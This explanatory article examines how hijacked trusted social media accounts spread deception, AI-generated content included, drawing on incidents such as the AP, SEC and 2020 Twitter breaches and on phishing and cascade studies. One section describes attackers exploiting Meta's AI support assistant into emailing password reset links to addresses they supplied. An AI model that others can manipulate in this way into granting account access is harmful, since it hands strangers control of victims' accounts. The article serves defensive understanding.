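# How compromised trusted accounts spread AI-generated deception through social networks

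## Compromised accounts, trust and cascades

A compromised account is a real social media account that its owner built up but someone else now controls without permission. Attackers use these accounts to run scams, spread malware and publish false news, and they can now use AI to generate the text, images or voice.

Suppose an attacker asks a language model for a short, urgent warning that a town's tap water is poisoned, and posts it from an account opened that morning with ten followers. A minute later the attacker posts the same words from the account of the town's newspaper, which has 100,000 followers, using a password that an editor typed into a fake sign-in page the day before. Because the text is identical, any systematic difference between the two outcomes comes from the account. Part of the difference is that the newspaper has ten thousand times as many followers. Those followers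 also have reasons to believe the newspaper, and the platform's software may treat an account with a ten-year record differently from one that is four hours old. This comparison does not show whether it matters that a machine wrote the warning.

### Kinds of deceptive account

The signatories of the EU's *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, among them Google, Meta and TikTok, commit to policies against a list of manipulative practices that includes fake accounts, account takeovers, impersonation and accounts that take part in "coordinated inauthentic behaviour". These categories overlap, but they differ in what the attacker starts with.

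A fake account is one that an attacker creates, with no real owner behind it. Fake accounts are easy to create because most platforms ask a new user only for a valid email address and rarely check other details, according to *Social Media Identity Deception Detection* by Alharbi, Dong and colleagues (2021). An attacker may register many false identities to gain influence in a network, which researchers call a Sybil attack. A sockpuppet is a single false identity that someone runs to support their own opinions or get round a ban. A research team cited in the paper bought 1,000 automated Twitter accounts for $57. AI has since made it cheaper to fill in the profiles, and scammers use it to mass-produce them, according to Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026). Meta reports removing one network of more than 500,000 accounts and Pages that used AI-generated images in Facebook Groups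 to find people for a gift-card fraud.

An impersonating account is a fake account that copies a real person or organisation. In the water case, it would carry the newspaper's logo and a handle one letter away from the real one. Alharbi and colleagues call the practice identity cloning. The attacker copies the victim's name, photograph and biography, on the same site or on one the victim has never joined, then sends friend requests to the victim's friends. The clone uses the victim's reputation but starts with no followers, and each person who accepts the request has to mistake it for the original. Meta reports that scammers who once posed as global celebrities increasingly pose as doctors, soldiers, financial advisers and other trusted local figures, whose identities are harder to check.

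An attacker who takes over an account does not have to imitate a real user's account, because, as *Online Social Deception and Its Countermeasures for Trustworthy Cyberspace* (2020) notes, a real user originally maintained it, with a normal history of use and established connections. Alharbi and colleagues call an account "compromised" if the owner can still log in and "hijacked" if the attacker has locked the owner out. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Hijacked accounts* uses "hijacked" for any unauthorised use of a person's account, whether on social media, email or a messaging app. The broader sense, in which the two words mean the same thing, suits the study of spread because followers see the same post either way. Whether the owner can still log in matters later, when someone has to delete the post.

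Some attackers prefer to let the owner keep using the account. Elmas (2022), in *The Role of Compromised Accounts in Social Media Manipulation*, found more than 108,000 Twitter accounts that attackers had used to push false trending topics. The attackers then deleted the posts, which made it easier to use accounts whose owners were still active.

The category can also include assets other than accounts. The DISARM Foundation's *Technique T0150.005*, an entry in a shared catalogue of disinformation methods, defines a "compromised asset" as anything belonging to someone else that an actor has entered without consent. The examples include a news agency's website and a Reddit community under new moderators. A hijacked account is the most common and simplest type, and the one for which follower numbers are meaningful.

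Coordination describes how accounts behave together, so any of the other kinds of account can take part in it. Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* policy defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour as a sophisticated form of deception in which false identities are central and the operators use adversarial methods to evade detection or appear authentic. For example, the newspaper's hijacked account could post the water warning while two hundred fake accounts reply that they feel ill. Meta removes the fake accounts, but where the operators have co-opted an authentic entity's Page or group, it may remove the operators and let the uninvolved people stay. Any compromised account raises the same difficulty, because deleting it, unlike deleting a fake account, punishes a victim. Deleting the newspaper's account would also cut 100,000 people off from a real source of news.

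Only a compromised account comes with real followers, a real history and any verification badge the owner had. Attackers who don't have such an account must manufacture substitutes. Meta's *First Half 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) lists, among the ways scammers prepare, letting accounts age until they look established, acquiring verified profiles, and stealing credentials from legitimate users. Ageing an account takes time and buying one takes money, and neither gives the attacker followers who know the owner.

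### Followers, exposure and cascades

Who is likely to see a post depends first on the follower graph, a map of the network in which each account is a point and a line joins each follower to the account they follow. On X (formerly Twitter) the line runs one way, since a reader can follow a newspaper that does not follow back, while a Facebook friendship runs both ways. The number of followers sets the size of the potential audience. The actual audience, counted in exposures (one person seeing the post once), is normally smaller, because many followers do not open the app that day or do not scroll far enough.

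Suppose Ana follows the newspaper and reshares the water warning. Ben, who follows Ana but not the newspaper, sees the warning one step further out, and if he reshares it, his followers see it at the next step. The original post and all the reshares that descend from it form a tree called a cascade. The account that published the original is the seed, and each step away from it is a generation.

Cascades of the same size can have very different shapes. In broadcast spread, many people get the post directly from one source. In viral spread, the post travels through a long series of reshares, and each person passes it to only a few others. *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) measures this difference by averaging the number of steps between every pair of accounts that posted the item. In a pure broadcast the average is about two, however large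 the cascade, because almost any two people who reshared the post connect through the source. In a branching cascade the average rises as the chains lengthen.

A cascade can also mix the two shapes. If a football club with a million followers reshares the newspaper's warning, a second broadcast begins inside the cascade, and it may be much bigger than the first.

An attacker who hijacks a large account does not need the post to go viral, because the post can reach the account's many followers immediately. A new account needs a chain of reshares or a single reshare by somebody with a large following, and either is rare. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work finding that over 99% of cascades end within a single generation. In their own data on about a billion Twitter cascades from 2011 and 2012, an item's popularity depended largely on the size of its biggest broadcast. *A Survey of Information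 Cascade Analysis* (2020) reports a similar result for the largest cascades on Weibo, the Chinese microblogging service. These cascades carried content of every kind, most of it presumably honest, so applying the pattern to a hijacker's false post is an inference.

### What a hijacker inherits

The most visible gain is the audience, which an attacker can get by taking a single prominent account. *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2015) describes another way, which is to combine many ordinary accounts into a campaign with a similar effect. Five hundred people with 200 followers each have as many followers in total as the newspaper, although some of those followers will be counted more than once.

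An attacker who takes over an account can gain its credibility as well as its audience. According to Egele and colleagues, followers trust an account either because they know its owner personally or because they accept the owner as an authority, such as a news agency. Here, an account is "trusted" when its followers or contacts already find its messages credible for either reason, and a "stranger" when it has no earlier relationship with the people who see its message. Trust and audience size need not go together. A cousin's account with 90 followers may be more persuasive to those 90 than any newspaper. Elmas found over 100,000 repurposed accounts, many of them possibly compromised, whose holders had changed the profile's identity but kept its followers, who may no longer have the same reason to trust the account. Trust also depends on the subject. People would expect a water warning from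 a local newspaper but would probably be surprised by one from a bakery's hijacked account.

A hijacker who takes over a verified account also gains its badge, which is weaker evidence of identity than it looks. On X, the blue checkmark means that the account has an active paid subscription and meets the eligibility rules. X no longer reviews these subscribers to confirm that they are notable and authentic, as it did under the previous process, but many users still believe that the mark certifies identity. X temporarily removes the checkmark when the holder changes the profile photo, display name or handle, which gives a hijacker a reason to leave the profile unchanged. Even a strict identity check would show who owned the account on the day of the check, but would be little evidence of who is using it now.

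The feed algorithm, which chooses and orders what each user sees, may also pass on some of the owner's standing to the hijacker. According to code that X has published, its main "For You" feed combines posts from accounts the user follows with posts the system finds elsewhere. Social Media Today reports that the ranking of posts from followed accounts depends on how the user has engaged with those accounts before. A resident who has opened the newspaper's posts every morning for years is therefore more likely to see the false one near the top, so the hijacker benefits from attention the newspaper earned. But the feed can also show a post from a stranger with ten followers to people who have never heard of the account, if the system predicts that the post matches their interests. On platforms that recommend posts this way, a ten-thousand-to-one ratio in followers is a poor guide to the ratio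 in exposures, which could be a good deal smaller.

Compromising an account gives an attacker access to its private messages and contacts, which is less visible to outsiders. For example, an attacker inside a newspaper's account can read old conversations and answer a town's press officer in an existing thread, which an impersonator who only copied the public profile could not do. MITRE ATT&CK's *Compromise Accounts* (2020), part of a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, covers using compromised profiles to create new connections to a target and to hijack existing ones. The account's contacts also give the attacker a route to the next account.

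Finally, a hijacker avoids some of the suspicion that falls on new accounts. Scammers age their accounts, which suggests that new accounts are trusted less, although it does not show how much less. Egele and colleagues argue that most detection systems of their time looked for accounts that attackers had created for abuse, and that such systems fail on compromised accounts because legitimate accounts have different characteristics. Other systems searched for many similar messages or for suspicious links, and they would also miss the water warning if the attacker posted it once, from one account, without a link. However, defenders can compare a new post with the hijacked account's long history of normal behavior, which they cannot do with a new fake account.

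### Trusted or stranger, human or AI

These advantages come from the account and existed long before language models. Finding out what AI adds requires varying both who writes the message and which account sends it, which gives four combinations. In the water case, the attacker could write the warning or have a model write it, and could post either version from the newspaper's account or the new one.

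| | Human-written message | AI-written message |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted sender | Measured, mainly with phishing emails that appear to come from a friend or colleague | Measured thinly, in email inside organisations; a gap for public posts |
| Stranger | Measured, as the baseline in phishing experiments | Measured, in tests of phishing and persuasion |

Comparing response rates down a column shows the sender effect, which is the rate for the trusted sender divided by the rate for a stranger with a comparable message. Egele and colleagues cite earlier research that found users are more likely to react to messages from accounts they trust. Comparing rates along a row shows whether people respond more, less or equally when a model has written the text.

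The hardest case to estimate is a hijacker who uses AI, because no known study has compared AI-generated posts from hijacked accounts with those from strangers' accounts. Any estimate has to combine results from separate experiments and assume how the effects of AI writing and a trusted sender interact. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of people act on a human-written message from a stranger, 20% on an AI-written one from a stranger and 40% on a human-written one from a friend. If the effects multiply, 80% would act on an AI-written message from the friend. They may well not multiply, because people who trust the sender may hardly examine the wording, in which case better wording would add little and the figure would stay near 40%. On the other hand, clumsy or uncharacteristic wording is one of the few clues that an account has been hijacked, and a model that imitates the owner well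 would remove it.

Most of the measurements come from email, where the usual outcome is a click on a link. Resharing a post in public differs because other people can see it, and the person resharing may fear looking foolish. Experimenters also do not normally take over real accounts, and a message that imitates a friend is only a stand-in for one sent from the friend's account.

The table also compares single messages, but attackers can use many accounts at once. If AI lets someone run a thousand plausible fake accounts with the effort it takes to steal one newspaper's password, those accounts could reach more people in total, even though each persuades fewer. Which approach reaches more people depends on how many people see each account's posts, how often they share them, and how many of the fake accounts the platform removes before anyone sees them.

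## How trusted accounts are taken over and how one takeover leads to others

An attacker who wants the newspaper's account needs either its login details or the help of a person or system that can change them. The newspaper's staff can guard the login details, but they don't control the phone company that delivers their login codes, the platform's support employees or, on Instagram for part of 2026, an AI assistant that sent password resets.

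### Phishing, reused passwords and app permissions

Phishing is tricking someone into giving away a secret, usually by leading them to a copy of a real sign-in page. Spear phishing is phishing aimed at a chosen person, with a message written to suit them.

At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time on 23 April 2013, the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, falsely reported two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Barack Obama. The tweet followed phishing attempts on AP's corporate network, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). The US Department of Justice later charged alleged members of the Syrian Electronic Army, a hacking group that supported the Syrian government, with using spear phishing and stolen passwords to hijack social media accounts. According to its announcement, a member of the group allegedly tweeted about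 a bomb at the White House from the account of a "prominent media organization" in April 2013.

The agency had almost two million followers. According to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013), people retweeted the message about 4,000 times in 15 minutes, roughly once for every 500 followers, before Twitter suspended the account. AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes, but by then the Dow Jones index had already dropped about 143 points, or 1%. Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message*, using Reuters data, reported a three-minute fall that briefly took $136.5 billion off the value of the S&P 500. KQED noted that prices recovered almost as fast once the agency and the White House denied the story, so the $136.5 billion is a poor measure of harm. The people who lost money were those who sold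 during the dip, and these reports don't give their number. The speed of the fall suggests that the damage came from the agency's direct audience, including people who trade on news, rather than from a long chain of reshares. AI had no part in it, as the tweet was one sentence of plain text, sent years before modern language models.

Twitter did not yet offer two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity after the password, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. Security experts had been urging the company to add it for years.

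An attacker can also get a password without contacting the owner. Break-ins at large companies have exposed millions of usernames and passwords, some of which also work on other sites because people reuse passwords. *Consequences of Connectivity* (Thomas, Li and colleagues, 2014) cites research that found 43% of users did this. The newspaper could lose its account because an editor once used the same password on a shopping site. Attackers also use software to guess weak passwords. In one attack on GitHub, a site where programmers store code, the guesses came from 40,000 internet addresses.

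Some attackers do not need the password. Many platforms let an owner authorise another program, such as a newsroom's scheduling tool, to post for them. The program receives a token that lets it post for as long as the token is valid. A dishonest app that promises more followers can ask for the same permission. Thomas and colleagues found that 70% of the spam tweets from hijacked accounts in 2013 came through a long tail of more than 9,900 applications. The other 30% came from Twitter's web and mobile sites, where the attacker needed direct access. The researchers could not tell whether the owner or the attacker had approved each application.

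### Phone numbers and platform staff

Two-factor authentication by text message is only as secure as the phone number. In a SIM swap, an attacker persuades a phone company to move the victim's number to a SIM card the attacker holds. The attacker then receives the victim's calls and texts, including any password-reset codes.

On 9 January 2024, hackers used a SIM swap to take over the X account of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. According to prosecutors, a man named Eric Council Jr. used a fake ID to impersonate someone with access to the account and got a phone store to give him a SIM card for that person's number. Fortune's *Alabama man pleads guilty to role in SEC social media account hack* (2025) reported that he passed the access codes to others, who broke into the account and posted from it. A court later sentenced Council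 to 14 months in prison.

The SEC's X account had no second login check when it was hacked. X's support team had switched off multi-factor authentication (two-factor and similar checks) in July 2023 at the request of SEC staff, who were having trouble logging in, and nobody turned it back on until after the hack (SEC, 2024).

At 4:11 p.m. the hijackers announced that the SEC had approved exchange-traded funds holding bitcoin, which would let people invest in the cryptocurrency through an ordinary share account. Bitcoin rose from about $46,730 to just under $48,000. At 4:26 staff used the personal account of the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to say that the post was false, and at 4:42 they posted a correction on the hijacked account. Bitcoin then dropped to around $45,200, about $1,500 below its starting price, so people who bought on the false news lost more than the amount of the initial rise.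 The false post was unusually believable because investors were expecting the decision, and the SEC did approve the funds the next day. A less plausible announcement from the same account might have moved the price much less.

Staff could delete the post and publish the correction because the hijackers had not locked them out. The SEC believes the hijackers lost access between 4:40 and 5:30, so they may still have been able to post when the correction appeared. The SEC did not mention AI-generated content in its statements, and the hijackers would hardly have needed AI to write a short announcement in official language.

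Platform employees can change login details for any user, so an attacker who tricks one of them can reach many accounts. On 15 July 2020, attackers phoned Twitter employees and claimed to work in the company's IT department. *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release* (Cooley, 2020), which summarises the findings of New York State's financial regulator, reports that four employees typed their login details into a phishing site. The attackers entered those details on Twitter's real system, and when it required a second proof of identity, some of the employees supplied that too.

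Attackers who broke into Twitter used stolen employee logins to get more of them. According to the company's *An update on our security incident* (2020), not all of the employees they first tricked could use the account support tools, but those employees' access let the attackers study how the company worked and find colleagues who could. With those colleagues' credentials, the attackers targeted 130 accounts, including those of Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk. They tweeted from 45, read the private messages of up to 36 and downloaded the full account data of seven. A strong password would not have protected the accounts, because the attackers reset the passwords with Twitter's internal tools.

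The hijacked accounts promised to double any bitcoin that people sent. The attackers stole just over $118,000, a small sum for accounts with millions of followers each. Several cryptocurrency companies quickly blocked transfers to the attackers' addresses, and Twitter stopped many accounts from tweeting while it investigated. The scam was also familiar, which probably put off many readers regardless of who posted it. The posts were text with a payment link, and neither Twitter nor Cooley mentions any use of AI.

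### Account recovery run by AI

Platforms have to help people who lose a password or phone, and every recovery process is also a possible way in for an attacker. In March 2026 Meta announced AI support for all Facebook and Instagram accounts, including help with password resets. Meta promoted the assistant partly as a defence against takeovers, according to The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot*, but within weeks attackers were using it to take over accounts.

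Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, describes the fault. A locked-out user could ask the assistant to email a password reset link. The system should have checked that the email address belonged to the account, but because of a bug it sent the link to whatever address the person supplied. Attackers could exploit the flaw from 17 April to 31 May 2026, according to Meta's *Notice of security incident* (2026) to affected users. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) list 20,225 people affected. In the Nebraska letter, Meta calls its count for that state an upper bound because the real owners may have requested some of the resets. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a higher total, but the figure Meta filed with Maine is safer to use.

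The best-known accounts taken over were those of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force, the service's most senior enlisted member. Hackers briefly filled both with pro-Iranian images and messages. Krebs on Security (2026), a cybercrime news site, reported that instructions had begun to circulate on the messaging app Telegram. The hackers had financial as well as political motives. They also took short usernames, which collectors buy, and two of these had a combined market value of more than $1 million, according to The Decoder.

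Reports disagree about whether two-factor authentication stopped the attack. The Decoder wrote that the attackers bypassed it entirely. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers said their method failed against any account that had multi-factor login switched on. Meta also wrote in its letter that a stranger could reset the password but could log in only if the owner had not enabled two-factor authentication. Meta has an interest in making the flaw look narrow, while hackers advertising a technique would be more likely to exaggerate its power, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that two-factor authentication did stop the attack.

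Meta's Nebraska count includes only accounts without two-factor authentication, so it can't show whether attackers got past two-factor on other accounts by another method. The Decoder cites a security blog, The CyberSec Guru, which reported that attackers fooled Meta's automated identity check with AI-generated selfie videos made from victims' public photos. That check is separate from a login code, and people who reported a two-factor "bypass" may have confused the two.

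How far AI was to blame is also disputed. The Decoder describes the attack as a prompt injection, in which someone gets a language model to treat hostile text as a legitimate instruction. Meta says that the assistant worked as intended and that the bug was in separate code. Either way, an ordinary check that refused to send a reset link to an unknown address would have stopped the attack. Attackers can also trick human support staff, as they did at Twitter, but an assistant can handle thousands of requests at once, and this one may have let attackers in for more than six weeks.

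AI's main role here was in giving the attackers access. Krebs on Security does not say whether AI made the pro-Iranian images, and neither outlet reports how many people saw them. Meta warned that the attackers may also have reached Facebook or Threads accounts that owners had linked to their Instagram accounts.

### Hijacked accounts that carried deepfakes

A deepfake is video, audio or an image made with AI to show a real person saying or doing something they did not. Several hijackers have published deepfakes through channels that viewers trusted. Some of the best-documented cases involve social media accounts and others involve broadcasters.

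On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into the television station Ukraine 24 and ran a false message on its news ticker, telling Ukrainians to give up their weapons and claiming that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy had fled Kyiv. A deepfake of Zelenskyy with a similar message appeared briefly on the station's website, as Michigan Public (2022) reported. Researchers did not think it was particularly sophisticated. Zelenskyy soon filmed a short video denying the claims, according to the *Russian War Report* (2022) from DFRLab, a disinformation research group. Kremlin supporters still amplified both the ticker and the deepfake on VKontakte, a Russian social network, so the false message went on circulating outside the station's audience. The hackers did not depend on the deepfake alone, since the ticker made the same claims in plain text, and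 no measurement separates the effects of the two.

In early December 2023, an Iranian group interrupted streaming television services and showed a fake news report with an apparently AI-generated presenter. Microsoft's *Iran accelerates cyber ops against Israel from chaotic start* described it as the first Iranian influence operation the company had seen in which AI was a key part of the message. IranWire noted that viewers in the United Arab Emirates, Canada and the United Kingdom reported disruptions that matched the hackers' claims. Those reports don't show how many people watched or believed the broadcast.

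Scammers were taking over YouTube channels before they began using deepfakes. *Cryptocurrency Giveaway Scam with YouTube Live Stream* (2022) describes 18 livestreams that promised viewers free cryptocurrency. The streams showed real interviews with people such as Elon Musk, recorded months or years earlier. All the channels dated from before 2015, and most had lost their earlier videos, so the study's assumption that the scammers had hacked them is reasonable. Between 900 and 46,000 people were watching each stream. The scammers sometimes ran several streams at once so that viewers would see the "event" on more than one channel and believe it was real.

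Security firms call this stream-jacking. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the attackers used ready-made phishing kits to take over prominent channels, then hid the owner's videos and rewrote the description so that the channel looked like Tesla's official one. Like the repurposed accounts Elmas found, such a channel keeps its subscribers but little of the owner's reputation. Bitdefender's *Stream-Jacking 2.0* (2024) reported that by 2024 attackers were using deepfakes as well as rebroadcast interviews. DFRLab's *Crypto-scam hosts pop-up livestream featuring a deepfaked Elon Musk* (2024) analysed one such stream, which looped a 200-second clip for hours. The clip showed a deepfaked Musk on a Tesla stage, reading a script that told viewers where to send their cryptocurrency. DFRLab thought the script resembled the output of a language model.

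*Give and Take* (2024) estimated that scam giveaway livestreams brought in $1.9 million from 399 senders, an average of nearly $4,800 each. It counted payments to cryptocurrency addresses on scam websites that arrived during a stream or within eight hours of its end. Half the value came from only 20 payments. Scammers therefore want as many viewers as possible, to find the few who will send a lot, and a channel with a large existing audience helps them do that. On Twitter, the same study found about one victim for every 1,000 scam tweets. The livestream total includes streams on any kind of channel, with real or fake footage, so it doesn't show how much stolen channels or deepfakes added.

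A case from January 2025 suggests that a hijacker may be able to get the most persuasive evidence without a deepfake. Hijackers took over the X account of Dean Norris, an actor in *Breaking Bad*, announced a cryptocurrency in his name and, according to The Independent, posted AI-generated photographs of him. When followers asked for more proof, the hijackers posted a five-second video in which Norris appeared to confirm that the coin was real. They are thought to have bought the video from him on Cameo, a site where fans pay celebrities for personal messages. DL News reported that the coin's market value reached $7 million within hours and fell by 90% after Norris recovered his account and exposed the scam. Market value is the latest sale price multiplied by the number of coins, so buyers lost less than that fall, though DL News did not give a figure.

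### How one hijacked account leads to another

A hijacker can use one account to steal others. The hijacker usually sends the owner's followers a link to a phishing page or a malicious program, then uses the accounts stolen this way to spread the link further. Attackers also use an employee's stolen mailbox to phish colleagues.

Thomas and colleagues measured this process on Twitter using 8.7 billion tweets containing links, which 168 million users posted between January and October 2013. These were about 61% of all tweets with links from that period. To tell hijacked accounts from fake ones posting the same spam, they looked at what happened afterwards. When an owner discovers a hijacking, the owner or Twitter usually deletes the spam and keeps the account, whereas Twitter suspends fake accounts.

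Their software grouped tweets that had nearly the same wording or the same link, then merged groups that shared many users. It kept the 16,206 groups that had at least 2,000 users. A month after data collection ended, the researchers sampled 1,000 tweets and 1,000 users from each group and checked which still existed. They labelled 1,699 groups by hand and used them to train a statistical classifier, which was 99.4% accurate. In uncertain cases it tended to classify a group as harmless, so it was more likely to miss hijackings than to report false ones.

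The classifier found 2,661 outbreaks of hijacking, involving 13.9 million accounts.

| | Hijacked accounts | Fake accounts | Ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts found | 13.9 million | 4.7 million | 17.3 million sharing popular content |
| Followers | Median of 100 | Fewer than 10 for half of them | Slightly more than hijacked accounts |
| Age when first observed | Median of 1.5 years | Under a month for half of them | About the same as hijacked accounts |
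| Share posting on the first day of a campaign | 30% | 65% | 44% |
| Median length of a campaign | 9 days | 1 day | 5 days |

The typical victim had 100 followers, far more than a typical fake account but far fewer than a newspaper. The hijackers made up for this by using many accounts. In the largest outbreak, they used 1.1 million accounts to advertise a weight-loss supplement over 23 days.

To test whether hijackings spread from person to person, the researchers downloaded the follower lists of the accounts in every group. In 88% of the outbreaks, they found victims who followed one another. On average, 56% of the victims in these outbreaks had a hijacked neighbour, meaning an account they followed or that followed them. The true share is probably higher, because tweets missing from the sample break some of the links. Using retweets as a benchmark, the researchers estimated it at about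 74%.

They then measured how a user's risk changed with the number of hijacked accounts the user followed. For each outbreak, they counted how many of those accounts had already posted the spam and calculated the share of users at each count who went on to post it. The risk was 0.1% for users following one hijacked account and 1% for those following twenty.

The researchers describe outbreaks as growing more virulent as more neighbours fall victim, but the risk rises less than this suggests. If each hijacked neighbour added a separate 0.1% risk, twenty would produce a risk of about 2%, twice what the study found. Each extra neighbour therefore seems to add less risk than the one before, perhaps because most people who would fall for the link have already done so.

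The figures also suggest that a typical victim could not keep an outbreak going alone. If 100 followers each have a 0.1% chance of losing their accounts, the expected number of new victims is 0.1. For an outbreak to reach thousands of people, some victims must have had many more followers, many victims must have shared the same followers, or the attackers must have kept adding new starting points. There is evidence for the last explanation. In 35% of the campaigns, the attackers used more than 100 fake accounts to start the spread, and most of those accounts joined more than a day after the campaign began, presumably to start new chains. How the other 65% began is unknown, although the researchers suggest that attackers may have bought a few hijacked accounts.

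Links between victims do not prove that the attack travelled along them. Friends who follow each other on Twitter could also pass on a phishing email, and they tend to use the same websites, so one stolen password database could expose a whole circle of them. Thomas and colleagues say they cannot be sure most hijackings spread within Twitter, but they argue that if password breaches were the main cause, a person's risk would not rise with the number of hijacked accounts they are connected to. Risk could still rise this way without any spread within Twitter, because people with many hijacked friends may be more like those friends in the sites they use and the offers that tempt them.

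The largest group of campaigns promised users more followers and took control of about 3.7 million accounts, 27% of the total. Some of these users may have signed up willingly, but the researchers count them as hijacked because they could no longer control what their accounts posted. Under a definition that requires the attacker to act without permission, some of them would not count as hijacked, and a few of the links between victims may show friends recommending an app to one another.

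The outbreaks spread slowly because each new victim had to see a link and act on it, and only 30% of victims posted spam on the first day. Thomas and colleagues infer that if Twitter had stopped every outbreak within 24 hours, it would have spared the other 70%. That figure is best read as an upper limit, because it assumes that the platform catches every outbreak and that everyone who posted later was still safe on the first day. Some of the later victims may already have lost their passwords by then, since the study dates each hijacking from the first spam tweet and attackers sometimes store stolen passwords for later use.

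About 60% of individual hijackings lasted a single day, measured by the dates on which spam appeared, and 90% lasted fewer than five days. Among the spam tweets that someone deleted, the median time to deletion was under an hour. The effects on owners seemed to last longer. After the spam stopped, 21% of victims never tweeted again, compared with 3% of a random sample of users, and 57% lost followers, compared with 18%. The hijacking itself probably explains only part of these differences, because victims had already been less active than other users, and members of the follower schemes may have unfollowed one another when they left.

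The study provides little evidence about cases like the AP tweet. It included only tweets with links, in groups of at least 2,000 users, so it would not have captured a single false report from one famous account. The spam it found mostly advertised weight-loss products, follower schemes and paid surveys. That spam had to get readers to buy something, sign up or type in a password, whereas a false news story only has to persuade them, so the two may spread at quite different speeds.

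The tenfold rise in risk was also measured only on Twitter and only in 2013, before attackers could use language models to write the messages that friends receive. Both Twitter and the attackers have changed a great deal since. More recent work has measured other aspects of the problem. Elmas studied over 19,000 false trending topics, which made up at least 20% of the top ten global trends on Twitter. *Understanding compromised accounts on Twitter* (2017) cites earlier research in which 13% of online adults reported that someone had taken over one of their social media accounts. Dissent (2024) reported in *41 State Attorneys General tell Meta to do better* that a group of American state attorneys general wrote to Meta in March 2024 about a "dramatic and persistent spike" in complaints about account takeovers. Some of the complaints were about hijackers who posed as a trusted friend in need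 and asked the owner's contacts for money. These sources report how many accounts were taken over or how many owners complained, but not which victim lost an account through which friend.

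## How much more people respond to a message from someone they trust

A hijacker may want an account's followers to click a link, give up a password, believe a false report or share it. Researchers have tested all four responses, but with different methods and comparison groups. A trusted sender's advantage over a stranger is much larger in getting people to give up passwords than in getting them to believe false reports.

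### Passwords and clicks

In April 2005, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues ran a real but harmless phishing attack on students at Indiana University (*Social Phishing*, 2005). They used simple off-the-shelf software to collect lists of friends from public social network pages, and kept only people in the university's address book. Each student in the main group received an email that seemed to come from a friend. A control group received the same message from an invented person. The email linked to a site outside the university that asked for the student's university password. The researchers checked the password against the real login system without storing it.

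When the email seemed to come from a friend, 349 of 487 students (72%) entered a valid password, compared with 15 of 94 (16%) when it came from an unknown sender. The rate was about 4.5 times as high when the sender seemed to be a friend. This ratio is uncertain because the control group was small, and a 95% confidence interval calculated from these counts runs from about 2.8 to 7.2.

The unknown sender was an invented person with a university email address, and the link included the university's domain name. The researchers suggest these details may explain why as many as 16% fell for it. An outsider might have fooled fewer people, and if only 8% had fallen for an outsider's message, the ratio would have been 9.

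The researchers also forged the friend's address rather than taking over the account. A student who replied to ask about the link would have reached the real friend, and some recipients did alert the friends, who thought they had caught a computer virus. A hijacker who controls the account can answer such a question, so a hijacked account may persuade more people than a forged address did. Other features of the experiment could make 72% too high for most settings. The students were 18 to 24 years old, and the researchers chose them partly for how much they had disclosed about themselves online. The result is also more than twenty years old.

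The students who trusted the sender seem to have paid little attention to anything else. The browser's address bar showed that the site did not belong to the university. After each login the site displayed a fake message about an overloaded server, and some students returned and entered their passwords repeatedly. Among science students, none of the 17 in the control group gave a password, but 77 of the 96 who received a message that appeared to come from a friend did. A programming error spoiled a further test by sending students a message that was addressed to someone else and appeared to come from themselves. Even then, 139 of 260 (53%) gave their passwords.

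Strangers can get a response from far more than 16% of people, at least when they only need a click. In January 2014, Benenson, Gassmann and Landwirth (*Unpacking Spear Phishing Susceptibility*, 2017) sent messages from invented senders to 1,255 people in Germany, nearly all of them students. Each message linked to supposed photos of a New Year's Eve party. Of the 975 people who received it by email, 20% clicked, compared with 42.5% of the 280 who received it on Facebook. The most common reason clickers gave was curiosity (34%), and 27% said the message fitted their situation. The invented senders had very common German names, and 16% of the clickers who explained why they clicked thought they knew, or might know, the sender.

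The researchers suggest that people may trust Facebook itself, expect informal messages there, or skim their notifications too fast to think. Details of the sender's Facebook profile made no significant difference. When the profile had photos, posts and friends, 39% clicked, compared with 46% when it was almost empty. The message therefore seems to have gained some credibility just from being sent on Facebook.

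It is hard to tell how much credibility Facebook added, because the researchers did not assign people to email or Facebook at random. They recruited the two groups in different ways and partly at different universities. An earlier experiment by the same research group found the opposite pattern, with 56% of email recipients and 38% of Facebook recipients clicking. Those messages greeted people by their first names, which Benenson and colleagues think made the emails more convincing. Using a first name may therefore affect how many people click as much as the choice between email and Facebook does.

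These click rates limit how large the sender effect can be. If 42.5% of people click on a stranger's link, a friend can do at most 2.4 times as well, because a click rate can't exceed 100%. If strangers become more convincing, the ratio will shrink even if trusted senders remain as persuasive as before. A more recent university phishing study helps to show whether AI has this effect, because it varies both the apparent sender and whether AI wrote the email.

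*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) studied Google accounts that criminals had taken over by hand. In a sample of 3,000 of the victims' contacts, people lost their own accounts 36 times as often as in a sample of 3,000 randomly chosen users. Hijackers typically searched a victim's contact list and sent those people phishing emails or requests for money, so the contacts faced many more attacks than other users did. If they faced eight times as many, a sender effect of 4.5 would explain the whole difference. The number of attacks per person is unknown, so we can't tell how much of the contacts' added risk comes from trust.

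### Belief

*The continued influence effect and situation models* reviews earlier research that found people are usually more persuaded by a message when they consider its source credible. A source with low credibility may also put them on guard. If an experiment finds that people respond more to trusted senders than to distrusted ones, the difference could therefore come from trust making messages more persuasive, distrust making them less persuasive, or both.

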